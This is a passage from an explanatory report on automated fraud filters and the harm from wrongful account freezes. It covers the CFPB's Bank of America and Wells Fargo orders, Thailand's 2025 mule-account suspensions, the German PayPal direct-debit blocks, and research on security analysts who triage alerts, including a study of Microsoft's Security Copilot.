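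| 8 June 2021 | Stopped refusing reports on the filter alone |

These automated suspensions began when customers reported fraud. A cardholder who reported a $600 withdrawal from a city she had never visited could lose the $600 and then lose access to the rest of her balance. The freeze also stopped new benefit payments from reaching the account.

The bank used the same filter to decide whether it owed the cardholder a refund, which depended on whether she had made the withdrawal herself, and whether she was entitled to use the account at all. An honest cardholder may be unable to prove that a thief used her card and still be entitled to next week's benefits, so doubts about the withdrawal did not justify freezing the account.

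The order does not name the three indicators, but assumed match rates can illustrate the effect of acting on any one of them. Suppose each indicator matches 60% of false reports and 2% of genuine ones, independently of the others. A filter that acts on any match catches 94% of the false reports (1 − 0.4³) and wrongly refuses 5.9% of the genuine ones (1 − 0.98³). Requiring at least two matches would catch only 65% of the false reports but wrongly refuse just 0.1% of the genuine ones. A bank with limited staff could restrict accounts with two or three matches first and have people examine those with one. A learned model that returned a score would allow finer distinctions, but a bank would lose that advantage if it froze every account above a single cut-off.

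The CFPB found that the bank refused about 188,000 reports from affected consumers based on the filter alone. It defines affected consumers as people whose reports the bank wrongly refused because of the filter's result and whose accounts it then froze or blocked, so most of the 188,000 reports were presumably genuine. According to the order, the bank also decided the reports of more than 100,000 cardholders this way. The order does not give the total number of false reports that the bank correctly refused using the filter, so the filter's precision is unknown.

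It was probably poor, though. With the invented rates above, 94% of refusals would be correct if half of all reports were false. At that rate, the bank would have had to refuse about 3.2 million reports to make 188,000 mistakes, which seems improbable for a benefit card programme in 12 states over eight months.

The bank's decision to take back refunds is harder to defend. It had already investigated these 11,000 Californian reports, told the cardholders that it had accepted them and issued permanent refunds. It then reversed those decisions using a filter that drew on less information than its investigators had. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only when a cardholder asked it to reconsider. The CFPB classed the practice as abusive, a legal term that covers taking unreasonable advantage of customers' inability to protect their own interests.

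### The fraud that the bank was facing

Bank of America had good reason to suspect many of the reports. National unemployment reached 14.7% in April 2020, and the rush of new claims gave criminals an opportunity. In *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, the CFPB acknowledged "a great deal of fraud" of two kinds. Identity thieves harmed eligible people who held legitimate cards, and a significant number of criminals obtained benefits and then falsely reported theft to get more money.

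The second scheme exploits the refund rules. A criminal withdraws $1,000 from a cash machine and reports that somebody else did it. If the bank cannot finish its investigation in ten business days, it must provisionally credit the $1,000 to get more time, and the criminal can withdraw that too. A bank that receives thousands of such reports has to investigate quickly or lose some of the provisional credits.

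The bank can defeat this scheme by refusing the refund, without freezing the account. A freeze is better justified when a criminal has obtained benefits in another person's name, because he would also receive every later payment to the card. The right test in that case is an identity check, which an impostor should fail and a real cardholder can pass within a day if the bank has enough staff.

An identity check cannot settle a dispute over a withdrawal, because a victim of theft and a cardholder lying about the withdrawal would both pass it. After the bank switched from freezes to blocks in March 2021, cardholders who verified their identity could use their cards again, but for nearly three more months the bank kept refusing their refunds based on the fraud filter alone.

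The bank also had a financial reason to keep the filter strict. It had promised cardholders "zero liability" for unauthorised transactions that they reported in reasonable time, so each claim it wrongly refused saved it a refund, at least until the regulators intervened. A threshold based only on the bank's own costs would therefore have meant refusing almost every doubtful report.

### How unmanageable the review was

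In September 2020, before the filter went live, the bank's staff wrote in an internal presentation that deciding whether an account was fraudulent would need a detailed review, "which given the volume, is unmanageable". The CFPB cited this as evidence that the bank knew, or should have known, that some accounts matching its indicators would be legitimate.

The claim can be roughly checked. The 188,000 refusals over 36 weeks averaged about 5,200 a week. If each report had needed an hour of work, about 130 full-time investigators could have handled them, at a total cost of $9.4 million if they were paid $50 an hour.

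These figures leave out the false reports, which someone would also have had to investigate. If the filter had refused nine false reports for every genuine one, the bank would have needed about 1,300 investigators and $94 million, still less than the $225 million it later paid in penalties, not counting any compensation to customers.

Money was therefore probably not the main obstacle, but time may have been. No bank could easily recruit and train 1,300 investigators in a few weeks of a pandemic while still facing legal deadlines. The volume of reports was a reason to sort them by software and start with those most likely to be genuine or urgent. But the filter's result alone did not justify a freeze, particularly since the bank could have used blocks from the beginning.

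The filter saved the bank's investigators time, but it also made more work for the bank's call centre, a state agency and the cardholders. Each wrong refusal could lead to a request for reconsideration, and each freeze to many telephone calls.

### Trying to get the money back

The CFPB found that in California the bank's refusal letters mentioned fraudulent or suspicious activity but not the freeze. From December 2020 the bank sent a second letter about the freeze, several days after the freeze had taken effect, but some cardholders never received one. A cardholder might therefore learn of the freeze only when a shop declined her card.

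Even people who were only reporting a theft faced long waits on the phone. Californian cardholders had to report thefts by phone, not online or at a branch. They first spoke to the main call centre for prepaid cards, then waited for a transfer to the only division that could accept their report. The average wait for that division nationwide was nearly two hours in May and June 2020, and over an hour from September to the start of December. The division had fewer than 300 agents through September and closed at night and on Sundays, although the bank had advertised dedicated representatives "24 hours a day, 7 days a week".

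Cardholders with frozen accounts spent hours a day on the phone, and agents sometimes cut them off or wrongly told them that the state had ordered the freeze. Even those who reached a helpful agent usually could not resolve the problem through the bank, because until 18 March 2021 it generally required Californians to verify their identity through the state's Employment Development Department.

The department had about 1,400 staff to handle an average of 6.7 million calls a week in July 2020. If all of them had spent 40 hours a week on the phone, they would have had 30 seconds per call. In August the department answered and resolved only 1% of calls. If each attempt had that same chance, a cardholder would have had to call 69 times for an even chance of getting help. The number of calls overstates the number of people who needed help, because callers who don't get help call again, which makes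 it harder for everyone else to get through.

Those figures date from just before the filter began, and the department may have improved during the autumn. But the bank knew the department was struggling, because their staffs met dozens of times that summer. According to the CFPB, the bank did not tell the department about the filter or the freezes before introducing them.

In principle, a Californian with a frozen account could have the department review her identity, but most callers could not reach anyone there. The department's staff had no time for each case, had not chosen the fraud indicators, and did not investigate withdrawals for the bank. A cardholder who got through might get the freeze lifted by proving her identity, but she still had to go back to the bank about the stolen money.

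The bank let some people bypass the department, but only if their complaint described a particular hardship and reached its executives through a state or congressional representative, a legal aid group, a private lawyer or the media. This helped people with connections or persistence. It also showed that the bank could verify identities itself, which it began to do routinely in March 2021.

The delays lasted weeks, and sometimes months. The CFPB found that cardholders incurred late fees and interest on other accounts and missed telephone and utility bills. Some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of their cars. Losing telephone service could also make recovery harder, since reaching the bank could take hours on the phone.

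### What the orders required

The two orders address different faults, and each has a gap.

| | Wells Fargo | Bank of America |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts covered | Consumer accounts with a suspicious deposit | Unemployment-benefit cards |
| What the bank must not do | Fully freeze an account when a lesser restraint is reasonable and sufficient to prevent further fraud | Refuse a report of theft, or freeze an account, solely because of an automated filter |
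| What it may still do | Stop all withdrawals, or all withdrawals and deposits, when reasonable and appropriate | Block a card on the filter's result until the cardholder verifies her identity |
| Compensation | At least $150 | The refused refunds, a lump sum for the effects of the freeze or block, and more for those who can prove greater losses |

Wells Fargo had already begun to use milder measures where appropriate, such as holds on individual deposits under Regulation CC, the US rules on how soon customers may use deposited money. The CFPB's order made this a requirement, but it still allows restraints that the bank calls "Block all Debits" and "Block all Debits and Credits". The second stops all money going in or out, so for a customer with rent to pay it is hardly different from a freeze. How much the order protects customers depends on how the bank interprets "reasonable and appropriate".

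Bank of America's order deals more with how the bank reaches a decision. When the bank investigates a report of theft, it must reasonably consider all relevant information, including its own records. So it can't comply with the ban on filter-only decisions by having an employee approve each refusal without looking at the case. The CFPB also required the bank to provide appropriate staff and resources to comply.

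The rule for freezes is weaker because it bans freezes based "solely" on a filter without specifying what else the bank must examine. An employee who glanced at the flag and agreed with it might satisfy the wording, although that would not be meaningful review. The ban also does not cover blocks, so a filter alone can still cut off a cardholder's access to her money. How long she loses access depends on how quickly she can pass the identity check.

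The order made that check easier by requiring the bank to let Californian cardholders verify their identity with it directly, including in person at its branches. The bank can send them to the state only in limited cases, such as when the state asks it to or the law requires it.

Neither rule would be enough alone. A ban on freezing accounts solely because of an automated filter would probably have changed little at Wells Fargo, where employees were already supposed to review the flags. Wells Fargo's rule on lesser restraints would have pushed Bank of America towards blocks earlier, but the bank could still have refused genuine reports of theft. Customers need proportionate restrictions, an investigation of the facts and a way to reach someone who can lift the restrictions.

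### Compensation, lawsuits and the orders' later status

At the time of the settlement, the CFPB estimated that Bank of America would pay customers hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation. An independent administrator was to handle claims for losses above the lump sum. The bank did not have to compensate people whom a state had found, or later found, to have been ineligible for benefits from the start.

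The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its own order the same day and fined Bank of America $125 million, on top of the CFPB's $100 million. The OCC (2022) also required compensation, but payments to customers under its order counted towards the compensation required by the CFPB, so the two amounts should not be added together. Wells Fargo's penalty was larger, at $1.7 billion, but it covered all the practices in its order, and the CFPB did not specify how much of it was for the freezes.

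Customers of both banks could accept compensation and still sue. Bank of America could not use its payment of the CFPB's penalty to ask a court to reduce a customer's damages. Customers would still have had to prove their cases, because neither bank had admitted the findings. Wells Fargo agreed that the CFPB could treat the findings as established in later lawsuits it brought against the bank, but this did not apply to customers' lawsuits.

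Wells Fargo (2025) announced the termination of its consent order on 28 January 2025, nearly 11 months before the latest date it could have expired. PYMNTS's *CFPB Terminates 2022 Consent Order Against Wells Fargo* also reported the termination. The order allowed for an early end once the bank had completed the required work. The bank is no longer bound by the order's specific rule on using lesser restraints, but the general ban on unfair practices still applies.

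Bank of America was under two orders, one from the OCC and one from the CFPB. The OCC terminated its order in June 2026, according to RegReport's *OCC bars 2 from banking work; terminates 3 previous orders of enforcement* (2026). Hill (2026), in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*, confirmed that this was the order about unemployment cards. The termination did not end the CFPB's order, which bans the bank from freezing accounts solely because of a filter.

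The CFPB's order still appeared to be in force in late June 2026, when the agency's case page, *Bank of America, N.A.*, listed no termination. The CFPB does record terminations, as it did when it ended a separate order about the same bank's mortgage data on 5 June 2025. It has also released other companies early, including Apple and U.S. Bank, as Banking Dive reported. Unless the CFPB ends this order early or takes the bank to court for violating it, it will expire on 14 July 2027.

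## Thailand and Germany in 2025: blocks that spread between institutions

Wells Fargo and Bank of America froze accounts on their own suspicions, but in Thailand and Germany in 2025, a problem at one institution led others to block funds or payments. Thai banks suspended money because it had come from an account that another bank, a victim or the police suspected. German banks stopped payments because a filter had failed at PayPal, the American online payment company.

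### How suspicion travels in Thailand

The Thai campaign was a response to heavy losses. The Nation's *Thai Central Bank Fights Back Against Digital Scams After Public Losses* puts the public's losses at 98 billion baht. According to *Stopping the getaway car*, a blog post by the software vendor BioCatch, scams took more than 6 billion baht ($188 million) in the second quarter of 2025. At that rate, it would take about four years to lose 98 billion. Thailand's central bank said that apps that emptied accounts without the victims' consent had disappeared since the start of 2025, after a peak of 7,444 cases in 2023. But scammers were still persuading people to send money themselves, and the authorities were receiving more than 1,000 new fraud reports a day.

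Scammers quickly move stolen money through mule accounts. Daranee Saeju, the Bank of Thailand's assistant governor, said that victims take about 20 hours on average to realise what has happened and report it (Khaosod English, *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong*, 2025). By then the first account is probably empty, so freezing only that account would recover nothing. "So we have to cast a wide net," she said.

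In Thailand, the Office of the Council of State's *Emergency Decree on Measures for the Prevention and Suppression of Technological Crimes* (2023, English translation) requires a bank with reasonable cause to suspect an account to suspend the transaction, notify the institutions that received the next transfer and enter the details in a shared system. Those institutions must then suspend it immediately, for up to seven days, while the police or the anti-money-laundering authority examine the case. If the officials find no evidence or don't reply in time, the banks must lift the suspension. A victim's telephone call starts a similar process, in which the victim has 72 hours to file a police complaint and the police have seven days to act on it.

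The second bank therefore has to act on the first bank's suspicion, even if it has known the customer for years and sees nothing wrong. According to AustCham Thailand, the Australian-Thai chamber of commerce, an amendment in April 2025 removed the detailed procedure and left regulators to set it. The digital ministry still cited the same sections and the seven-day limit in September 2025, so the 2023 text is a good guide to how the system worked, but it may not match the exact rules in force.

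The amendment also gave banks a reason to block more. LawPlus' *Financial Institutions and Business Operators Are Liable to Damages* (2025) explains that the amendment made banks liable for damage caused by technology crimes. In Elkan's formula, a higher cost for a missed theft lowers the threshold for blocking, but nobody has shown that this is why banks suspended so many accounts in September.

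Since 1 August 2024, Thai commercial banks have also used their Central Fraud Registry to exchange the names of customers they suspect. The Bank of Thailand and Thai Bankers' Association's joint press release, *ภาคธนาคารร่วมมือแลกเปลี่ยนข้อมูลข้ามธนาคาร* (2024), describes this as a move from dealing with the "account" to dealing with the "person". A bank can list a customer on its own suspicion, without a police report. The other banks then cut off electronic access to all her accounts until she proves the facts. By September 2024, the banks had acted against more than 15,000 names.

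According to the Bangkok Post's *BOT clamps down on mule accounts*, Thai banks had closed 1.75 million mule accounts belonging to 134,000 depositors by December 2024, or about 13 accounts each. The central bank planned to extend its list of mule-account owners to electronic wallets and digital-asset firms in March 2025. Digital-asset firms must treat all three grades of listed owner (black, dark grey and light grey) as high-risk, according to Baker McKenzie's *SEC sets new standards to combat mule accounts in digital asset businesses*.

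### One account, 420 suspects

Suppose a flagged account has paid 20 others, and each of those has paid 20 more. If no account appears twice, 20 + 20² = 420 further accounts come under suspicion within two steps. A third step would add 8,000.

The suspicion also gets weaker with each step. Suppose five of the first 20 accounts are mules and the other 15 belong to shopkeepers who have sold something to the thief. The shopkeepers have paid 300 suppliers, landlords and staff, none of them mules. The five mules have paid 100 accounts, of which 25 are mules. The share of mules therefore falls from 25% of the first 20 accounts to about 6% of the next 400.

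| Step from the flagged account | Accounts | Mules among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Second | 400 | 25 | about 6% |
| Both | 420 | 30 | about 7% |

A bank would miss 25 of the 30 mules if it stopped after the first step. If it also took the second step, it would catch all 30 but suspend the accounts of 390 innocent people.

The harm to those people depends on what the bank suspends. Suppose the thief took 100,000 baht, and the flagged account sent 5,000 to each of the first 20 accounts, which passed all of it on to 400 more in payments of 250. If the banks hold only the amount each account received, they tie up 200,000 baht, twice the theft, because they count the same money at both steps. If each account also contains 30,000 baht of the owner's money, freezing all 420 accounts ties up another 12.6 million.

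Even the milder measure can freeze an innocent person's own money. If a shopkeeper in the first group has already spent the 5,000 baht on supplies, the bank holds that amount from her other money. If she has only 3,000 baht, her balance may appear as minus 2,000, and she can't use any of the 3,000.

### September 2025

By mid-September the government's Anti-Online Scam Operation Centre and the commercial banks had widened their search of money trails. According to The Nation's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday* (2025), the central bank said this had led to more suspensions and affected more citizens. On 15 September, however, the authorities said there had been no significant increase. The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025) gives their figure of about 10,000 accounts suspended between 7 and 11 September. Both statements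 could be true if the search had widened some weeks earlier, or if the number of suspended accounts stayed level but more of them belonged to innocent people.

More than 1,000 fraud reports a day would make over 5,000 in those five days, so banks suspended at most about two accounts per report on average. A typical search therefore fell far short of the 420 accounts in the example, though a few searches could have spread widely. Daranee said that only accounts that had received money from mule accounts were affected, which suggests that banks usually stopped searching close to the mule account.

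Trairong Phiwphan, who commands the cybercrime police, said criminals were also using stolen money to buy goods from unsuspecting vendors, then reselling the goods for cash (The Phuket News, *More bank accounts may be frozen*, 2025). A genuine sale could therefore put an honest vendor one transfer away from a mule account. Some vendors knowingly staged false sales for a commission, he added, and their accounts would show much the same payments. In another scam, a scammer sent 100,000 baht to a child's account, claimed it was an accident and persuaded the child to forward it.

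Officials insisted that banks were holding only the disputed sum. The Nation's *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure* (2025) reports that Wisit Wisitsora-at, the digital ministry's most senior civil servant, said the accounts stayed open and that a full freeze required a formal order under criminal procedure law. But some customers said their whole account had been frozen, and others reported a negative balance. Thai Newsroom's *Merchants seen insisting of cash payment as account freezing spreads* (2025) relays cases collected by a Facebook page, including an account frozen twice over a transfer of 860 baht.

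The central bank confirmed the negative balances and traced some to police orders to hold more money than the account contained, as in the shopkeeper's case above. It traced others to a separate error on 1 September, when several banks failed to update the day's transactions. The reports of whole accounts being frozen are second-hand, but there are reasons to believe them. A hold larger than the balance has the same effect as a freeze. Trairong also said that commercial banks automatically freeze accounts that suddenly receive large sums from unusual sources, a different measure from the one Wisit described. And on 15 September the authorities promised to tell banks to "suspend only the suspicious amount", which suggests that some banks were not already doing so.

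### How many were innocent

Reports differ on why Daranee's office released only 11 of the more than 100 cases it reviewed on 14 September. The Nation reported that most of the others had a direct link to the fraudulent money trail. But Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025) quotes her as saying that only 11 were released immediately "due to verification limitations", which would mean that staff had been unable to check the rest.

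Officials also disagreed about the 1,300 people who had contacted the centre's hotline. Wisit said that only 300 had given the necessary information, and that 10% of those were released while the rest stayed suspended because they behaved like mules. A day later the national police chief, Kitrat Panphet, said that 300 callers "were verified as innocent", 1,000 could not be confirmed and 30 accounts had been unlocked, according to The Nation's *Police chief targets mule accounts, promises 12-hour unlock for innocents* (2025). Kitrat's figures imply that the 270 people Wisit suspected of being mules were innocent and still waiting for their money.

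Neither set of figures shows what share of suspensions were mistaken. The people who called were a small, self-selected part of those affected. A direct link to the money trail is also poor evidence of guilt, since a vendor who sold a refrigerator to a scammer would have one. The reviewers checked whether the account's transactions looked normal and whether its owner was on a watchlist. But a busy stall takes many small payments from strangers and soon pays the money out to suppliers, so its account may look similar to a mule's.

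### What merchants did

Shops and street vendors put up signs refusing transfers, and people queued at cash machines to empty their accounts. Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026) reports that the central bank later attributed the withdrawals to fear of the freezes and said that people were paying normally again by October. But Chiang Mai Citylife's *Vendors continue using QR Payments despite mule account freeze risks* (2025) found that vendors at one market kept accepting QR payments because many customers carried no cash.

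Wisit tried to calm small traders by pointing out that most of the transactions under scrutiny were for hundreds of thousands of baht or more. But merchants have more to fear than other customers because they receive so many payments. If one transfer in 100,000 leads to a hold, a stall that takes 100 transfers a day has about a 31% chance of at least one hold in a year, compared with 0.06% for someone who receives five transfers a month. The stallholder can bear that risk if the bank holds only the price of a meal, but she can't tell in advance whether it will hold that amount or block the whole account. If she thinks she could lose the use of the account, refusing transfers is a sensible precaution.

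### Faster release, wider lists

By 16 September the authorities had changed several rules. Banks were to suspend only the disputed sum and tell the customer the same night, by text message or in the app. Customers who called the hotline had to give their name, identity number, account number and bank. If the check cleared them, the bank would release the money within four hours, or one working day at most, down from three to seven days. The police promised a 12-hour turnaround. Khaosod English reports that the banks would hold three review sessions a day, at 11 a.m., 3 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pattaya Mail adds that the central bank gave priority to merchants and small sums.

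The new deadlines look achievable if banks provide the staff. Even if all 10,000 people suspended in a week appealed, each session would have about 480 cases. At 20 minutes a case, 80 reviewers across the banking system could finish them in two hours. Reaching the hotline was probably harder, because it had too few lines and the police had to open two of their own numbers to callers. Kitrat also responded to allegations that officers had asked for bribes to unlock accounts, and invited anyone with evidence to come forward.

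The central bank also promised a system to find and release innocent accounts without waiting for their owners to complain. That would help people who don't know whom to call and give the banks a more accurate count of their mistakes.

The campaign continued, and the authorities closed over 351,000 mule accounts between October 2025 and June 2026, or about 9,000 a week, according to Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026). They also froze assets worth more than 3.6 billion baht. The government credited the crackdown with helping 862 victims, about one for every 400 accounts closed, and preventing losses of more than 82 million baht. These figures understate the benefit if the closures also deterred thefts that nobody can count.

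Draft criteria announced in August 2026 move back towards blocking all of a person's accounts. Once the authorities identified the owner of a mule account, every bank would cut off that person's access, including at cash machines. Banks would also freeze high-risk accounts before any victim had reported a crime. Thairath's *Government Advances Crackdown on Mule Accounts to Expedite Victims Refunds* (2026) quotes a government spokeswoman who acknowledged that this "may affect innocent citizens" and directed them to the same hotline. Freezing accounts earlier could save money that is gone after 20 hours. But a vendor whom the police mistook for a mule would lose access to all her accounts, whereas under the 2025 rule she would lose only the disputed payment.

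The central bank and 11 industry associations agreed on a further framework in September 2026, which includes a database of high-risk people linked to the fraud registry. The Thaiger's *Bank of Thailand and lenders tighten customer checks against illicit money* says that participants must also weigh the effects on legitimate customers. The governor, Vitai Ratanakorn, defended the approach in The Straits Times' *Thai central bank targets money flows behind scam networks*: "We cannot arrest them, but we can strengthen our systems, create bottlenecks".

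### How much of this was automatic

Blocks in Thailand spread mostly through legal duties and official orders. The duty to suspend the next transfer applies to any suspicion, whether from a model, a clerk or a victim's phone call, and the police could order suspensions directly. Trairong did not specify whether the automatic freezes he described came from a fixed limit on incoming sums or from a learned model. Officials describe the registry as a system for exchanging names, although Fintech News Singapore's *Thai banking fraud crackdown* describes it as analysing the banks' data. The figure of 10,000 suspensions a week isn't broken down by cause, so the share that began with a model is unknown.

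This limits what better detection could have achieved. Even a perfect model would have flagged the mule who bought the refrigerator, and the rule on transfers would then have put the shop that sold it under suspicion.

### PayPal's missing filter

When a German customer pays online with PayPal, PayPal often collects the money from her bank by direct debit. It uses its own filter to remove fraudulent debits before submitting the rest. This filter failed, according to it-daily's *PayPal glitch leads to banks blocking billions in direct debits*.

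The checks stopped working over the weekend of 22 August 2025, according to *PayPal Fraud Glitch* (2025), a post on the fraud consultant's blog Frank on Fraud. Banks noticed a wave of unauthorised debits on Monday 25 August and began to stop payments. The newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung broke the story on Wednesday 27 August. Fintech News Switzerland lists Bayerische Landesbank, Hessische Landesbank and DZ Bank among the first to suspend PayPal's debits, and TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions* names the same three banks. The association of German savings banks, which has more than 300 members, confirmed the unauthorised debits. Payments Industry Intelligence's *European banks scramble after PayPal payment glitch sends billions* reports that regulators were informed in Germany and in Luxembourg, where PayPal has its European headquarters.

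The best-known figure, 10 billion euros, is less certain than its wide circulation suggests, because the other outlets repeat it from Süddeutsche Zeitung, which did not specify its sources. Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*, which carries a Reuters report, also cites a banking source who gave only a wide range. Süddeutsche Zeitung wrote that banks had flagged "millions" of suspicious debits. Even with nine million debits, a total of 10 billion euros would mean an average of more than 1,100 euros each, which is a lot for an online purchase. Either the true total was lower or the banks stopped many more debits than they had flagged.

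Some evidence suggests that they did. The Association of German Banks said that its members responded in various ways, and David Meyer in The Register cites Süddeutsche Zeitung's report that some stopped all PayPal transactions. A bank's software may have flagged the individual debits, but stopping every transaction from one company looks more like a manager's decision. No bank has publicly explained whether a model, a fixed rule or a person imposed the block, and nothing suggests that a regulator ordered it.

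Holding every debit can be the right choice for a short time. PayPal's filter had kept fraud rare among the debits that reached the banks, and the banks' own checks probably relied on that. Suppose holding a legitimate debit costs 1 euro in delay and paying a fraudulent one costs 80. By Elkan's rule, a bank that can't tell the debits apart should hold them all if more than 1 in 81 is fraudulent. The fraud rate might be 1 in 10,000 with the filter working and 1 in 50 without it. Losing the filter would then justify holding every debit until the bank could sort them, even though the honest merchants' payments had not changed.

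The blocks kept money in customers' accounts and delayed payments to merchants. Otto, a large German retailer, temporarily stopped accepting PayPal, according to *PayPal Payments Disruption Eases In Germany After Banks Block Suspicious Direct Debits*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. The savings banks reported a significant effect on payments throughout Europe. PayPal acknowledged only delays "for a small number of accounts", according to PaymentsJournal's *PayPal Disruption Leads to Fraud Surge at German Banks*.

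Frank on Fraud reports that the blocks lasted about two days, after which banks still had backlogs to process. As with Microsoft's mistaken alerts, many institutions had trouble at once because they shared a supplier, but the shared supplier also made the German case easier to repair. Once PayPal's filter worked again, a bank could lift one block and release all the waiting payments together. PayPal also promised to reimburse merchants in full for legitimate sales. Thai banks had to check each suspended customer separately, because restoring a customer's money depended on what they could find out about that person.

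## Studies of the people who review alerts

At Wells Fargo and in Thailand, people were supposed to check what had been flagged by software or by tracing the money. Most studies of how well people do this kind of checking tested security analysts, and two tested professional fraud analysts. None of the studies below tested bank staff who decide whether to freeze an account, so their findings apply to that decision only by analogy.

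### What analysts mean by a false alarm

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 people at seven centres, five of which monitor other organisations' networks for a fee. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate rather than a measured rate. The analyst said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", and added that the team still had to look at them. One survey respondent reported finding a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 in every 200. Fourteen of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed.

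Many of these alarms are accurate. Several interviewees distinguished a false alarm, where nothing relevant to security has happened, from a "benign trigger", where the rule correctly detects an activity that has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java goes off constantly at companies that knowingly run old versions. The interviewee who gave that example also had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". Those words are also a command for deleting part of a database, so each sale set off an alarm for an attack on the customer's website. One interviewee thought that benign triggers made up most of the alarms in a typical centre. This may help explain why an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that practitioners did not consider false positives a serious problem.

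A more sensitive detector would not remove benign triggers, because the missing information is about the organisation. At one centre, analysts wasted effort on a surge of unusual network traffic that came from a new security tool. Nobody had told them about the tool, and even the networking team at the next desks did not know about it. At another, analysts investigated heavy traffic from a customer to an outside company until they learned that the customer had just bought that company. A benign trigger at a bank might be a customer's transfer of her savings to a solicitor she has never paid before. The payment is unusual, but she is buying a house, which the bank can find out only by asking her or somebody who knows.

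Respondents also described pressures that have little to do with the evidence. Analysts at monitoring companies pass doubtful alarms on to the customer for fear of missing something, while centres that judge analysts by the number of cases they close encourage quick dismissals. Some respondents' centres received more than 100,000 alerts a day with fewer than 20 analysts. Even 20 analysts working eight hours each would have less than six seconds per alert.

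Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants through managers they knew, mostly in Britain, and relied on participants' own accounts. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine-learning tools, so the results describe work before language-model assistants arrived.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the security centre that protects the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Slides by Yang (2024) list 227 reports of real attacks since 2002 alongside these alerts. Even if all 227 attacks had happened in the four years of the alert data, the centre would have had about 507,000 alerts for every reported attack. This ratio does not measure the alerts' precision, because one attack can set off thousands of alerts and some attacks go unnoticed. The centre's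 research network, with 17,000 users, also differs from a bank's network.

Analysts can be right about an alarm without being able to say why. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from that centre. The employees' decisions were correct in 83% of cases, but they rarely gave a correct justification. Twelve people are too few for a precise estimate, but the finding fits the earlier survey, in which 11 of the 20 respondents agreed that they sometimes rely on experience and intuition. Intuition may help an analyst decide, but it is much less useful to a colleague who has to check the decision or a customer who wants to dispute it.

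### Why rare attacks get through

People miss more threats when threats are rare, even if each threat is just as visible. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested this by simulating clerical work with emails that contained sensitive personal information. Each participant handled 300 emails, of which 3, 15 or 60 (1%, 5% or 20%) were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy declined logarithmically as attacks became rarer, so halving the rate from 2% to 1% would reduce accuracy about as much as halving it from 20% to 10%.

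Some of this could be good judgement, because when attacks are rare, a doubtful email is more likely to be harmless and a sensible person needs stronger evidence before reporting it. But Sawyer and Hancock describe a loss of the ability to detect and respond that goes beyond this adjustment. Their experiment is a limited guide to security centres because the task was clerical and each participant in the 1% condition encountered only three attacks.

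Sawyer (2015) likewise found that people were more accurate when targets appeared more often in simulations of driving, cyberattack and battlefield decisions, although they reported a heavier workload. Sawyer's *Cyber Vigilance* reports that performance in a simulated cyber-defence task also fell when events arrived faster. A reviewer whose queue moves fast and contains few real threats therefore has two disadvantages.

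Sawyer and Hancock warn of a "prevalence paradox", in which people become more likely to miss the remaining attacks as automation removes others. Whether this happens depends on which alerts the software removes.

| What the software does | Real attacks left for people | Harmless alerts left | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Stops 90 attacks by itself and leaves the harmless alerts | 10 | 9,900 | 0.1% |
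| Closes 95% of harmless alerts, and two attacks by mistake | 98 | 495 | about 17% |

An email filter that blocks most attacks before they reach employees makes those employees worse at spotting the rest (second row). Triage software mostly has the effect in the third row. In the Microsoft funnel described earlier, about one in seven cases that reached an analyst needed action, which is between Sawyer and Hancock's two higher rates. Good filtering of harmless alerts should therefore help analysts stay attentive as well as save them time.

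Attacks are now rarest among the alerts that the software closed. In the third row, the software closed 9,407 alerts, of which two were attacks, or about one in 4,700. Anyone who samples these alerts for missed attacks will face a far lower attack rate than in the experiment's hardest condition.

Automation also changes what analysts learn. New analysts learn what normal activity looks like by working through obvious attacks and obvious false alarms, and software now handles many of these. The cases left for them are harder, and they have had less practice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites recent research on knowledge work in which people who received fluent help from a language model had a strong sense of understanding but learned the least. That research was not about security analysts, so a loss of skill among them is an inference.

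### Time saved

Microsoft has published the best-known estimate of how an AI assistant affects analysts' speed. James Bono, Justin Grana and Alec Xu of Microsoft studied the company's Security Copilot in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*. Copilot uses a language model to summarise incidents, interpret suspicious scripts and turn plain-English questions into log searches.

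A study of Copilot used 180 days of records from 2024, covering 95,522 incidents at 89 organisations that adopted it and 88 that did not. It paired each adopter with the non-adopter that had the most similar likelihood of adopting, based on size, industry, country and software. It then compared how much resolution time changed at the adopters and at their partners over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups, such as a month of unusually difficult attacks.

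Adopters took about 3% longer than expected to resolve an incident in the first month and were about 13% faster in the second, but neither result was statistically significant. From the third month they were 30% faster, which was barely significant. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from almost no saving to about 50%. Other versions of the calculation gave savings of 23% to 34%, though several were not statistically significant.

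Bono, Grana and Xu acknowledge that they have not shown that Copilot caused the saving. A security team may hire more analysts in the same month that it buys Copilot, and the organisations that expect to gain most from Copilot are the most likely to buy it. The study also excluded incidents that took more than 12 hours, which probably include many of the serious ones.

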